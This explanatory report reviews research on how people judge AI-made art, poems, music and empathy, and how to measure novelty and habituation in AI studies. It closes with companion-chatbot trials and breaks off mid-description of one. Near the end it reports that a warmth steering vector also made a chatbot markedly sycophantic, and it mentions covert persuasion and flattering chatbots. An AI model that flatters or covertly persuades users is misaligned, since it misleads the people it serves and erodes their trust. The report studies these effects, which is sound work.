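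In a crossed design described by Music Business Worldwide, Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes played listeners four human pieces and four AI pieces, each labelled "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and asked whether they had imagined a story. Listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when a piece had the AI label, whether a human or an AI had composed it. This measure is useful because it concerns what listeners imagined while the music played, although it relies on their own reports.

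Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people to compare passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with GPT-4 versions. The book retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and participants chose which version better matched a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. They chose the AI version 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels therefore raised the AI's share by 13.7 points, from a minority of choices to a majority.

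Part of that shift may come from Queneau's reputation, because the human label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels and got similar results, but only with AI models as judges. In the main test, the labels swayed those models more than they swayed people. The models chose the AI version 29.8% of the time with true labels and 64.1% of the time with swapped ones. Developers who use AI models to grade creative writing should hide the author's identity from the models too. Showing both versions side by side may also have enlarged the shift, through the contrast effects that arise in mixed sets.

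### When nobody names the author

Most pictures online carry no reliable label, so viewers have to guess whether AI made them. In late 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander posted an "AI Art Turing Test" of 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 made with AI. He left out AI images with obvious defects. Respondents guessed which pictures were AI-made and named their favourite. The median respondent identified 60% correctly.

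Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 9,152 people who had judged whether their own favourite picture was made by a human or by AI. They called it human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. After adjustment for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, the gap between favourites and other pictures was 22.1 percentage points. Recognition of famous paintings does not explain this gap, because it was nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) and human-made ones (22.4), and was 22.6 among people who had seen none of the pictures before.

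Of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed a person had made it. The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take the test, and the pictures were selected to be hard to identify, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

There are several ways to explain the link between liking a picture and crediting it to a human:

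- Believing that a person made the picture increases the pleasure of looking at it.
- People treat their pleasure as evidence. If a picture moves them, they conclude that someone with feelings must have made it.
- Something else in the picture, such as an air of deliberate intention, raises both the liking and the guess.
- People like their answers to fit together.

In the Turing test, people chose a favourite after guessing the sources, so they may have chosen from among the pictures they had already judged to be human. Chen and colleagues therefore also reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which the rating came first. In that experiment, 230 people read five poems by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT 3.5, rated how good each poem was on a seven-point scale, then guessed who wrote it. Each extra point in the rating was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point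 rise in the chance of a "human" guess, even though the AI poems had a higher average rating (5.30) than the human ones (4.18).

Asking people to rate a work before they guess its author does not settle whether belief about authorship drives liking or liking drives belief. People can suspect an author by the second line and report it only at the end, and the consent page had told them that the study was about authorship. Other evidence in the data is mixed. In the Turing test, the link between liking a picture and believing a human made it was strongest among people who disliked AI art (24.8 points), as expected if belief drives liking. But it was still 16.6 points among those most enthusiastic about AI art, who have less reason to enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it.

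Porter and Machery had also told participants in two other groups who wrote the poems. Ratings were 0.81 points higher when participants heard that named poets had written them than when they heard that an AI program had. In the group that guessed, poems that people believed to be human scored 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI. The two numbers could be similar by coincidence, so they don't establish that belief causes the whole link between belief and ratings in the guessing group. The 0.81 is the effect of labels that researchers assigned, some with famous names, while the 0.89 is a correlation that may mix several causes.

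Researchers often infer too much from correlations between what people believe about a work's authorship and how much they like it. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, reports that readers liked poems less when they thought AI had written them, though they liked the actual AI poems at least as much as the human ones. The paper concludes that bias about authorship drives the ratings. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Grassini and Koivisto's experiment on pictures. In both cases, participants had to guess whether AI made each work, so they may have guessed that it did because they disliked the poem or picture.

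Randomly assigning labels can show that beliefs about who made a work change how much people like it. Testing whether liking also changes those beliefs requires changing people's enjoyment without changing the work, for instance by playing pleasant music and seeing whether they attribute more pictures to humans. Chen and colleagues suggest also drawing attention to the outside source of the pleasure. If people had been using their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the link between enjoyment and attribution should then weaken.

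### Is the penalty a bias?

Calling the penalty a bias assumes that the maker shouldn't matter. Many philosophers of art would disagree, and their standard example is forgery. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius hailed a newly discovered *Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. In 1945 Han van Meegeren confessed to painting it, and its reputation collapsed even though the canvas hadn't changed.

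Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that the painting was exactly as beautiful after the forger's confession as before. It lacked originality, which belongs to the history of art and not to the look of the canvas. Denis Dutton replied in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that this separation is artificial, because a work of art is a performance and we admire it as something a person achieved. A listener thrilled by a pianist's speed has good reason to be less thrilled after learning that an engineer sped up the recording, though the sound is identical.

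Ordinary people seem to side with Dutton. In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), Newman and Bloom asked people to value originals and perfect duplicates of various objects. They traced the special value of original art to people seeing it as a unique creative act and to the artist having physically touched it. Buyers of digital art also care about how a work was made. *But Can You Draw It Live?* describes artists who post time-lapse videos and livestreams to show clients, and sometimes accusers, that they do the work themselves. On this view, paying less for an AI picture is not a mistake, because the buyer wanted evidence of human skill and didn't get it. The penalty is also largest for meaning, as this view predicts.

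Authorship is a proper ground for some judgments but not others. Who made a picture cannot change how colourful it is, yet de Rooij found a small penalty for AI labels on such perceptual ratings, though from only six studies. Authorship also cannot change whether a passage sounds Cockney, yet labels influenced how Haverals and Martin's readers judged this. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman defended the concern with forgery by arguing that knowing two pictures differ in origin can teach us to see differences we had missed. His argument applies to a Vermeer beside a van Meegeren, but not to the same passage scored higher under a different name, because there is no difference in the text to find.

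Missing human effort alone also doesn't explain the results for the prize-winning stories. If it did, stories credited to a person with AI help should have lost less than stories credited to AI alone, but both lost the same amount. Readers may have assumed that the AI did nearly everything in both cases, which would make the equal penalty easier to explain. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who found the same artwork less creative and less awe-inspiring when it carried an AI label. The paper argues that AI art threatens the belief that creativity is uniquely human. People may mark AI art down to protect that belief, which is a different motive from valuing an artist's achievement.

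The penalty for an AI label is therefore partly a reasonable preference and partly an error, and the balance depends on what people are asked. They can reasonably consider who made a picture when they say how much they would pay for it or how much they admire it. But if the label changes how they rate its colours or its fidelity to a style, they are making a mistake. Errors that come from unfamiliarity could fade as people see more AI work, but the preference may last longer, because people who value human achievement for its own sake have no particular reason to stop doing so.

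### What blind ratings measure

Researchers often treat ratings without labels as the fair test of quality. But if two sets of works differ in how human they look, part of the gap in their ratings may come from what people guess about them:

blind gap = content gap + (difference in share believed human × value of that belief)

In Porter and Machery's experiment, readers judged 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones to be human-written. Even if believing a poem was human-written raised its rating by the full 0.89 points, this six-percentage-point difference would add only 0.06 × 0.89, or about 0.05 points, to the AI poems' lead of 1.12. Belief about authorship therefore explains almost none of that lead, which came from something readers preferred in the poems themselves.

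The result can be very different when people guess wrong in a consistent direction. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), listeners who saw no labels heard one calm piece by an AI and one by a person. 76.5% thought the AI piece was human, and only 19.6% thought the human piece was. If belief in a human composer added the same 0.89 points here, these mistakes alone would give the AI piece about half a point over the human piece. Among listeners who preferred the AI piece, 94.1% believed it was human, partly because so many listeners made that mistake.

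If liking a piece affects people's guesses about who made it, keeping only those who guessed correctly will make AI work seem worse than it is, because the people who correctly identify an AI piece will include too many who disliked it. A crossed design avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people believe about the source.

Researchers also cannot predict from a blind test how people will judge a work once they know its source. If the 0.81-point label effect applied equally to every poem, the AI poems in Porter and Machery's experiment would still lead by about 0.3 points under truthful labels. GPT-4 lost its narrower lead in the style test when the labels were truthful.

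## Measuring how responses change with repeated exposure

Most of the experiments on arguments, pictures and stories recorded one response per person, usually at a first encounter with a particular text or chatbot. Ma and colleagues cite research on activity trackers, virtual reality and gamified lessons that found engagement jumped at first and then fell. To find out how an AI affects people who are used to it, researchers have to keep measuring over repeated exposures until the responses settle.

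### A lasting effect inside a falling curve

Suppose a study-planning chatbot raises students' motivation, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a paper planner. Four points of the effect last for as long as students use it. Another 6 points are a novelty effect that halves every two sessions. The total effect at session s is

effect(s) = 4 + 6 × (1/2)^((s − 1)/2)

This gives an effect of 10 points at session 1, 7 at session 3, 5.5 at session 5 and about 4.4 at session 9. A four-session study would find an average of 7.8 points, nearly twice the lasting effect.

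Four sessions are too few for a researcher who notices the decline to work out where it will stop. For example, a second invented chatbot has no lasting effect, only a novelty effect that starts at 10 points and halves every four sessions.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting effect of 4 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| No lasting effect | 10.0 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

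Over the first four sessions, the two chatbots differ by at most 0.2 points. By session 9 the gap is 1.9 points, which a reasonably large study can detect.

How many sessions a study needs depends on how noisy its data are. If motivation has a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 800 students, the standard error of each session's effect is 1 point. The researcher fits a curve whose unknowns are the lasting part of the effect, the novelty part and the speed of decay. If chance errors in different sessions are unrelated, the standard error of the lasting part is roughly 8.8 points after four sessions, 3.0 after six, 1.6 after eight, 1.2 after nine and 0.7 after twelve.

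With eight sessions, the study has about a 70% chance of showing that the lasting effect is above zero, and with nine it has about a 90% chance. A four-session study would need about 50 times as many students to match the precision of a nine-session one, so adding sessions is a far more efficient way to improve precision than adding students.

The novelty effect halves four times over nine sessions. If it halved every month instead, a study would need four months to cover the same four halvings. Researchers seldom know in advance how fast novelty will fade, and they also assume that it fades along a smooth curve. It could drop quickly and then linger at a low level for a year, and researchers who fitted a smooth curve would count the remaining novelty as a lasting effect. It is therefore sensible to report the effect in the last few sessions, and whether it was still changing, next to any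 forecast from a curve.

### When early results are too low

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, study changing responses in Microsoft's product tests. They call the opposite pattern a primacy effect: engagement with a new technology grows as people adopt it. (Psychologists also use "primacy" for the extra weight people give to the first items in a list, which is unrelated.)

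If the planning chatbot's 6 points of novelty were replaced with 6 points of initial dislike that faded at the same speed, and its lasting effect stayed at 4, the effect would be −2 at session 1, 1 at session 3, 2.5 at session 5 and 3.6 at session 9. The average over the first four sessions would be 0.2. A four-session study could therefore make one chatbot look very effective and the other nearly useless, even though their lasting effects are identical.

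Initial dislike and novelty can also occur together. If curiosity fades faster than dislike, the effect first falls and then rises, so even the direction of the early trend can mislead.

A curve may rise because students stop minding that the planner is an AI, or because they learn what to ask it. Learning what to ask is a real benefit of practice that each new user would show, whereas next year's students might dislike the AI less from the start. Researchers can separate the two causes by asking students about their attitudes to AI at each session and by having independent judges rate the students' requests.

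### Run-in periods

A run-in lets novelty fade before the comparison begins. If the study treats the first four sessions with the novelty-prone planner as a run-in and uses sessions 5 to 8, the planner's average is 5.0 instead of 7.8. With an eight-session run-in, the average for the next four sessions falls to 4.2.

These figures assume that the run-in gets users used to the behavior being tested. A month of ordinary chats gets them used to chatting, but not to flattery or political argument that begins afterwards. Run-ins therefore work best for comparing two versions of an AI that people already use, as in the 2026 field experiment on covert persuasion, which had a four-week run-in. They work less well for comparing AI with no AI, because half the users would have to give up the AI after the run-in, and losing a familiar tool has effects of its own.

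A run-in can also hide lasting influence. For example, a companion app might make people 3 points more willing to confide in AI during the first month and another 1 point during the second, with both changes lasting. If a trial starts comparing two versions of the app in month two, both groups have already gained the 3 points, so the comparison doesn't show that change. The trial could correctly find little difference between the versions and leave readers believing that the app had hardly changed anyone. Measuring everyone before the run-in and keeping a randomly chosen group who never get the app would reveal the early change.

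A campaign whose voters will use its chatbot only once should skip the run-in, because the novelty effect is part of what it needs to measure.

### Following both groups over time

Researchers who skip the run-in can measure the same people repeatedly and watch the effect change. They need a control group measured on the same dates. Say motivation among the chatbot's users falls from 60 in week 1 to 52 in week 9, while among students with paper planners it falls from 50 to 48 as exams approach. The change in the effect is

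(52 − 60) − (48 − 50) = −6

Without the control group, the researcher would attribute 8 points to fading novelty instead of 6. Economists call comparing the two groups' changes difference-in-differences, and Sadeghi and colleagues use it to detect novelty and primacy effects in ordinary product tests.

In one of their examples, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news page with a button for the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, but the increase shrank day after day. The researchers believe that people who wanted their webmail were clicking the familiar spot and getting the wrong program. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them. The shrinking effect showed that the early response was temporary, but the researchers had to know the product to see that confusion was a likelier cause than novelty.

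In another example, with about 300,000 users in each group, an application showed one group a special page instead of its regular page on the first launch after an update. That group's views of the regular page were 5.1% lower in the first three days and 1.2% lower in week 3. Since the special page appeared only once, most of that effect would have disappeared whether or not users got used to it. The week 3 result was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude from this that there was no long-term impact. However, the result's p-value implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 3% to a rise of 0.5%, so a lasting loss of 2% was still possible.

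Repeated measurement itself distorts results. People remember their earlier answers, tire of the questions, or start thinking about a subject because the survey keeps raising it. A control group surveyed on the same schedule removes distortions common to both groups, but not reactions specific to one. For instance, a weekly question about loneliness might lead users of a companion app to reconsider the app itself. Researchers can check for this by randomly choosing some people in each group to answer only at the end. If the final effect is 4 among people questioned weekly and 2.5 among the rest, the weekly questions added 1.5, and the effect on ordinary users is probably closer to 2.5.

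### New and experienced users on the same date

Difference-in-differences has a weakness that matters a great deal for AI. A holiday, a scandal about chatbots, a new version of the model or any other event that changes the effect between January and March looks like habituation.

Staggered starts deal with this by letting chance decide when each person begins. In March, those who started in January have two months of experience and those who start in March have none, but both use the same version in the same month. Here are some invented effects, each measured against a group that never starts:

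| | Effect in January | Effect in March |
|---|---|---|
| January starters | 10 | 5 |
| March starters | – | 8 |

In March, experienced users respond 3 points less than new users, and this difference is due to experience. New users in March respond 2 points less than new users did in January, which experience cannot explain because neither group had any. With only January starters, researchers would have attributed the whole 5-point drop to habituation.

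People waiting to start in March may try other chatbots first. They would then be less new to AI than they seem, and the comparison would understate the change. Researchers should ask them whether they used other chatbots, or pay them to avoid AI until they start if the wait is short.

Staggered starts require more people because they split the sample. Sadeghi and colleagues give formulas which imply that, with eight weekly periods, nine groups and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's responses in different weeks, a staggered design needs 4.5 times as many people as difference-in-differences to reach the same precision. They also simulated a 14-day test in which an effect faded at a rate of 0.33 per day. Difference-in-differences estimated the rate at 0.34 with a standard error of 0.05. The staggered design gave 0.58 with a standard error of 2.1, which is too imprecise to be useful. Researchers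 who only want to compare new with experienced users on one date can use three groups (early start, late start and never), and then they need only 1.5 times as many people.

The extra cost is easier to justify when a model update is likely. If an update just before session 5 raised the planner's lasting effect from 4 to 6, the measured effect would rise from 6.1 to 7.5 instead of continuing to fall. Someone unaware of the update might conclude that students were getting better at using the planner. Freezing the version avoids this problem, but that version may no longer be available when the results are published. If researchers can't freeze it, they should record which version produced each conversation and start a new random group right after any large update. Even then, experienced users may find the update itself novel, which can close part of the gap between them and new users.

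### Post-period comparisons

Advertising researchers at Google had the same problem. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the quality and number of search advertisements changed people's willingness to click on later ones. They could not isolate this slow change while two groups were seeing different advertisements, because small shifts in the immediate effect, from the season or from system updates, could swamp it. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for those shifts with statistical modelling.

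The researchers added a post-period, in which both groups got the same version at the same time after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they experienced before. The researchers also compared the groups under identical conditions before the treatment, to check that randomisation had worked.

A post-period gives results only after the treatment ends, so the researchers added a way to track the change as it happened. Each day, they gave the new version to a fresh random sample of users who otherwise nearly always saw the old one. They compared these newcomers with people who had been seeing the new version all along. For 10 changes to the advertising system, the difference between the two groups grew and then levelled off, roughly following exponential curves with the same rate. These curves describe group averages, so they do not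 show how any one person changed.

Google's short tests could suggest that showing more advertisements would make more money, but people shown too many poor ones gradually became less willing to click. Partly because of this finding, Google halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years.

The same design can test whether AI's effects on people last after the exposure ends. Researchers could give one group a flattering chatbot and another a frank one for eight weeks, then have both groups discuss a quarrel they had with a friend, using the same chatbot or none. A difference between the groups at that stage would show that the flattery had changed the users themselves.

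This measures persistence after use ends, which can differ completely from the lasting effect during use. A planner might keep students' motivation 4 points higher for years, yet have no effect a day after they stop using it. A school deciding whether to renew its subscription would care mostly about the 4 points.

Switching everyone to a common version can also reintroduce novelty. If everyone ends up with the frank chatbot, it is new to one group and familiar to the other. Google's changes were probably too subtle for this to matter much, but a sudden change in a chatbot's personality is hard to miss. It would be fairer to switch everyone to a third version that is new to both groups, or to give people a few weeks to get used to the common version before measuring.

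### When people leave the study

Long studies give participants more time to drop out. Take 100 users of an AI, half of whom experience an effect of 2 points and half an effect of 8. The mean is 5. By week 10, 60% of the first half have left, so 20 of them remain alongside all 50 of the others. The new mean is

(20 × 2 + 50 × 8) ÷ 70 = 6.3

Because some participants left, the average effect seems to have grown by a quarter, even though no individual's effect changed. The same departures would also hide a 1.3-point drop in everyone's effect.

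A simple check is to look at the week 1 answers of the people who stayed. Their mean was already 6.3, so the apparent growth came from a change in who was answering. Sadeghi and colleagues similarly warn against plotting effects by the number of days people have used a product, because those with the most days are probably its most loyal users.

The check reveals the problem, but researchers still have to choose which average to report. The effect on people who keep using the AI is 6.3. If everybody had kept using it, the mean would be 5. If the 30 who left now get no benefit, the average across the original 100 is 4.4, which is the best guide for an employer deciding whether to offer the AI to its staff. To get that last number, researchers must keep surveying people after they stop using the product, which is usually worth paying for.

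Attrition does the most damage when it differs between groups. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that reviews education research, gives its highest rating to an experiment only if the difference in dropout rates between treatment and control groups is small enough, given the overall dropout rate. Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, applied this standard to 18 experiments on tutoring software in American schools. Ten did not report dropout separately for each group, so readers cannot tell whether they met the standard. Of the eight that did, three had too large a difference.

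### The argument over computers in schools

Education researchers argued about novelty effects long before generative AI. In 1983 the educational psychologist Richard Clark contended that learning comes from the teaching method, and that the medium used to deliver it, whether film, television or computer, adds nothing. One of his explanations for studies that favoured computers was novelty. He suggested that students try harder with an unfamiliar machine, but that the extra effort fades.

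The best-known figures in this argument come from Kulik, Bangert and Williams's review of studies in secondary schools, which *Microcomputers for Basic and Vocational Skills* (Anzalone and Conrad, 1984) reproduces in full. Across 48 studies, teaching with computers raised examination scores by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. The gain was 0.56 in studies of up to four weeks, 0.30 in studies of five to eight weeks and 0.20 in longer ones.

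The evidence for a decline is weak, even though the three numbers look like a decay curve. The shortest group had only eight studies, and their average has a standard error of 0.26. The difference between the shortest and longest groups is 0.36, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.89. Kulik, Bangert and Williams called the link with duration borderline. One or two results may have produced most of the difference. Two studies in the whole collection found gains of about 1.5 standard deviations, and if both were in the shortest group, the other six studies in that group would average only 0.25.

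Even a reliable difference between short and long studies would not show that any student's response had faded, because the studies involved different students. Kulik, Bangert and Williams suggested that longer use might weaken the benefit, but also that short studies might be better controlled and so more accurate. Their figures give little support to the second explanation. Gains were almost the same in randomised studies as in others (0.32 against 0.34), and in studies where one teacher taught both groups as in others (0.28 against 0.30).

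A better reason for doubt is that an earlier review of pupils tutoring other pupils, which involved no new machine, had also found larger gains in shorter studies. A tutoring scheme can be a novelty too, but the pattern may come from something common in short studies, such as teaching one topic and testing exactly that topic. The pattern was also not universal among computer studies, since Clark found no sign of it in the 59 college-level evaluations that Kulik, Kulik and Cohen (1980) pooled in *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching*.

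In schools, however, studies have continued to find smaller gains over longer periods. Leite and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper in which tutoring software produced a gain of 0.52 in short studies, 0.06 over a semester and −0.02 over a year or more. In their own 18 experiments, the gain was 0.33 for up to two weeks, 0.45 for up to three months, 0.23 for up to six months and 0.11 beyond that. The initial rise doesn't fit a simple novelty effect, but only the 0.23 estimate is precise enough to distinguish from zero.

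The type and timing of the tests made at least as much difference. Gains averaged 0.48 on tests written by the researchers and 0.20 on standardised tests. They averaged 0.46 when measured immediately after the teaching and 0.16 at the end of the school year. If short studies more often use the researchers' own tests and give them straight away, they will report larger gains even if students never tire of the software. To separate these explanations, a trial would have to give the same students equally demanding tests of the same kind throughout the year, and have some classes start using the software later than others.

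### Generative AI in education

Recent research on generative AI seems at first to show the reverse of Clark's pattern. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a review of experiments on learning mathematics, updated every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies and 6,061 people, with an average gain of 0.52 standard deviations. The estimated gain is 0.39 for one hour of teaching with AI and rises by 0.14 with each doubling of the hours, reaching about 0.81 at eight hours.

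Novelty could have produced most of the gain even though the gain doubled with longer use, because a test score reflects everything a student has learned so far and can keep rising while each hour adds less. On this curve, the first hour adds 0.39, the second 0.14, and the third and fourth about 0.07 each. Either fading interest or ordinary diminishing returns would produce that shape. The shrinking steps are also partly a result of the model the researchers chose, in which each doubling of time adds the same amount.

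The comparison is again between different studies, 17 of which did not randomise. Strohmaier and colleagues examined one characteristic at a time and warn that they have not separated the effects of characteristics that occur together. Gains were 0.68 where AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 where it replaced one. If the longer studies more often kept the teacher, the comparison would attribute some of the teacher's effect to hours of use. None of the 37 studies measured how much students already knew about AI, so the review can't compare students who were new to it with those who used it routinely.

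More confident claims warrant caution. A widely cited 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and Fan put ChatGPT's effect size on learning at 0.87 and, according to Government Technology, included a recommendation about using ChatGPT for four to eight weeks. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a 2026 audit in which O'Neill examined 14 meta-analyses on AI in education and found serious problems in all of them.

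*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont that followed the same students, though only for a week. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, then took tests without AI immediately and a week later. Those with AI scored higher both times, but by less after a week. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

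The students used AI for only one assignment, so the decline reflects how long the gain persisted, not habituation to repeated use. Novelty may still have contributed to the initial gain, since students with AI also reported enjoying the work more. But the AI was equally new in both kinds of use, so novelty does not easily explain why the gain faded for one and lasted for the other. Students who never worked through the material themselves probably had less to remember. More motivated students may also have been more likely to use the AI as a tutor, so randomly assigning how students use it would provide stronger evidence.

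## What longer studies of AI companions show

An AI companion is a chatbot that offers friendship, romance or emotional support. The lasting effects of using one for weeks are harder to judge than whether students in the Vermont experiment remembered their topic a week later, because three outcomes can change independently. Enjoyment is how pleasant people find the conversations. Attachment is how much they want to continue them and would miss them. Benefit is whether people end up less lonely or in better health. For example, someone may enjoy a companion without benefiting from it, or miss one they had stopped enjoying.

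### Fifteen minutes of company

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several single-session experiments. In one, run in April 2023, people spent 15 minutes chatting with a GPT-3 chatbot, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group chatted with the same chatbot but was told it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

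| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, and better than YouTube. Its advantage of nearly 12 points over doing nothing is well supported, but the other comparisons are less certain. The reported test statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference between the chatbot and YouTube that runs from about 1 point in YouTube's favour to 8 points in the chatbot's. The chatbot could also plausibly be 6 or 7 points better or worse than the stranger.

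The extra 3-point drop in loneliness in the deceived group is weak evidence that knowing the listener is a machine reduces the benefit. Only 37% of that group believed they were talking to a person, and the researchers excluded the rest, so the comparison is no longer randomized. Those who remained had started 9 points lonelier than the people with the openly artificial chatbot, which left them more room to improve.

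A later experiment with 1,381 people gives better evidence about the effect of what a chatbot says. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with GPT-4, which had different instructions for each group. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a bot that would only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar left it roughly unchanged. Novelty cannot easily explain the 6.6-point gap between companion and assistant, since both groups talked to a chatbot. Part of the gap may come from labeling, however, because every message from the assistant carried a note that it was AI-generated.

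### Feeling heard by a machine

Jessie's users felt more heard than the assistant's users did (71 against 25 on a 100-point scale), and feeling heard was associated with the relief. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) describes an experiment that varied whether a reply came from AI or a human and which source people were told it came from. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that these two effects cancelled out when the labels were truthful, so people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

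*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people who described their own emotional situations. An AI wrote every reply, but people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human. People who suspected that AI had helped the supposed human also found the replies less empathic. Ratings were lower mainly for replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

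That pattern makes sense if people want to be cared for by someone who can care about them. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when it was labelled as coming from a human rather than an AI, but no easier to understand. They rated advice credited to a human working with AI no more empathic than advice credited to AI alone, which is similar to the result for the prize-winning stories.

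The 2026 paper on empathy in text found no such loss, but its participants judged passages. The replier's sincerity may matter more to people who receive replies to their own troubles, as Rubin and colleagues' participants did.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the source. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people given a choice tend to pick a human, even when they rate AI empathy higher. Those who use a companion app anyway probably mind that it is artificial less than the average person does, so studies of random volunteers may overstate the label effect among actual users.

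What people are told about a chatbot's motives can also affect how they respond to it. In a 2023 experiment at MIT, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave everyone the same chatbot but described it to some as caring, to others as manipulative and to a third group as having no motives. People who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The researchers also saw signs of a feedback loop, in which users' expectations shaped what they wrote and the chatbot's replies then confirmed those expectations. Advertising a chatbot as a caring friend could therefore change the conversations people have with it, at least at first.

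### Relief that has to be renewed

In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues assigned some participants to chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while others only rated their loneliness once a day. Among those who chatted, the average loneliness rating fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day, which is consistent with a novelty effect, then smaller but roughly constant over the other six days.

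Loneliness also declined from day to day, but it declined in the comparison group too, by about 1.4 points a day, even though those people only answered a few questions.

The relief returned with each session but had mostly gone by the next one. The chat group's average loneliness score before chatting was 36.6, no lower than the comparison group's, which works out at roughly 35 or 36. If the relief had lasted overnight and built up, the chat group would have begun its later sessions less lonely than the comparison group. The 2026 journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes the result as "momentary reductions in loneliness".

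More people dropped out of the chat group (23%) than out of the comparison group (14%), though analyses that included them gave similar results.

A University of British Columbia trial tested whether texting with a person or a chatbot has effects that last beyond the conversation. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting an unfamiliar first-year student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. On day 15, loneliness was about 9% lower than at the start among students who texted a peer and about 2% lower in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

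Sam did improve students' mood compared with journaling, so the trial agrees with De Freitas and colleagues' results better than the headlines suggest. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants about loneliness minutes after a chat, while the students in the trial were asked after the two weeks were over.

The peer may have done better because students more often responded in kind to a person, although Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suggests that giving support helps as much as receiving it. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Fisher reports in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that 33% of students kept in touch with their partner after the trial, while 14% kept chatting with Sam. An anonymous stranger in another city might not have helped as much. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, notes that students have many chances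 to meet people, and that companions could be worth more to someone isolated.

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Researchers saw enjoyment of chatbots fade before modern language models arrived. In a study published in 2021, Croes and Antheunis had people talk every few days for three weeks to Mitsuku, an older chatbot that relied on hand-written rules. According to De Freitas and colleagues, people found it less enjoyable and more predictable over time. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that the study had no control group, so some of the decline may have come from people tiring of the study. Mitsuku also had a limited stock of responses, which is less of a problem for today's systems.

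Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much stronger test in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with its user through behavior such as joking, claiming feelings and experiences, sharing things about itself and showing personal interest.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Using pairs of warm and cold replies, the researchers found a pattern, called a steering vector, that makes the model warmer when added to these numbers and colder when subtracted. They applied it to the open model Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very warm). They used steering rather than a simpler written instruction because users can persuade a model to abandon an instruction. In simulated chats, requests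 to change manner shifted the instructed models by about 4 points on a 10-point scale and the steered model by less than 0.25.

The vector that made the AI warmer also steeply raised its sycophancy scores, so the trial cannot show whether people responded to the warmth or to the flattery.

The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each person to one version of the chatbot, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats. Of those who started chatting, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between versions. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, in points on 100-point scales except where it gives standard deviations.

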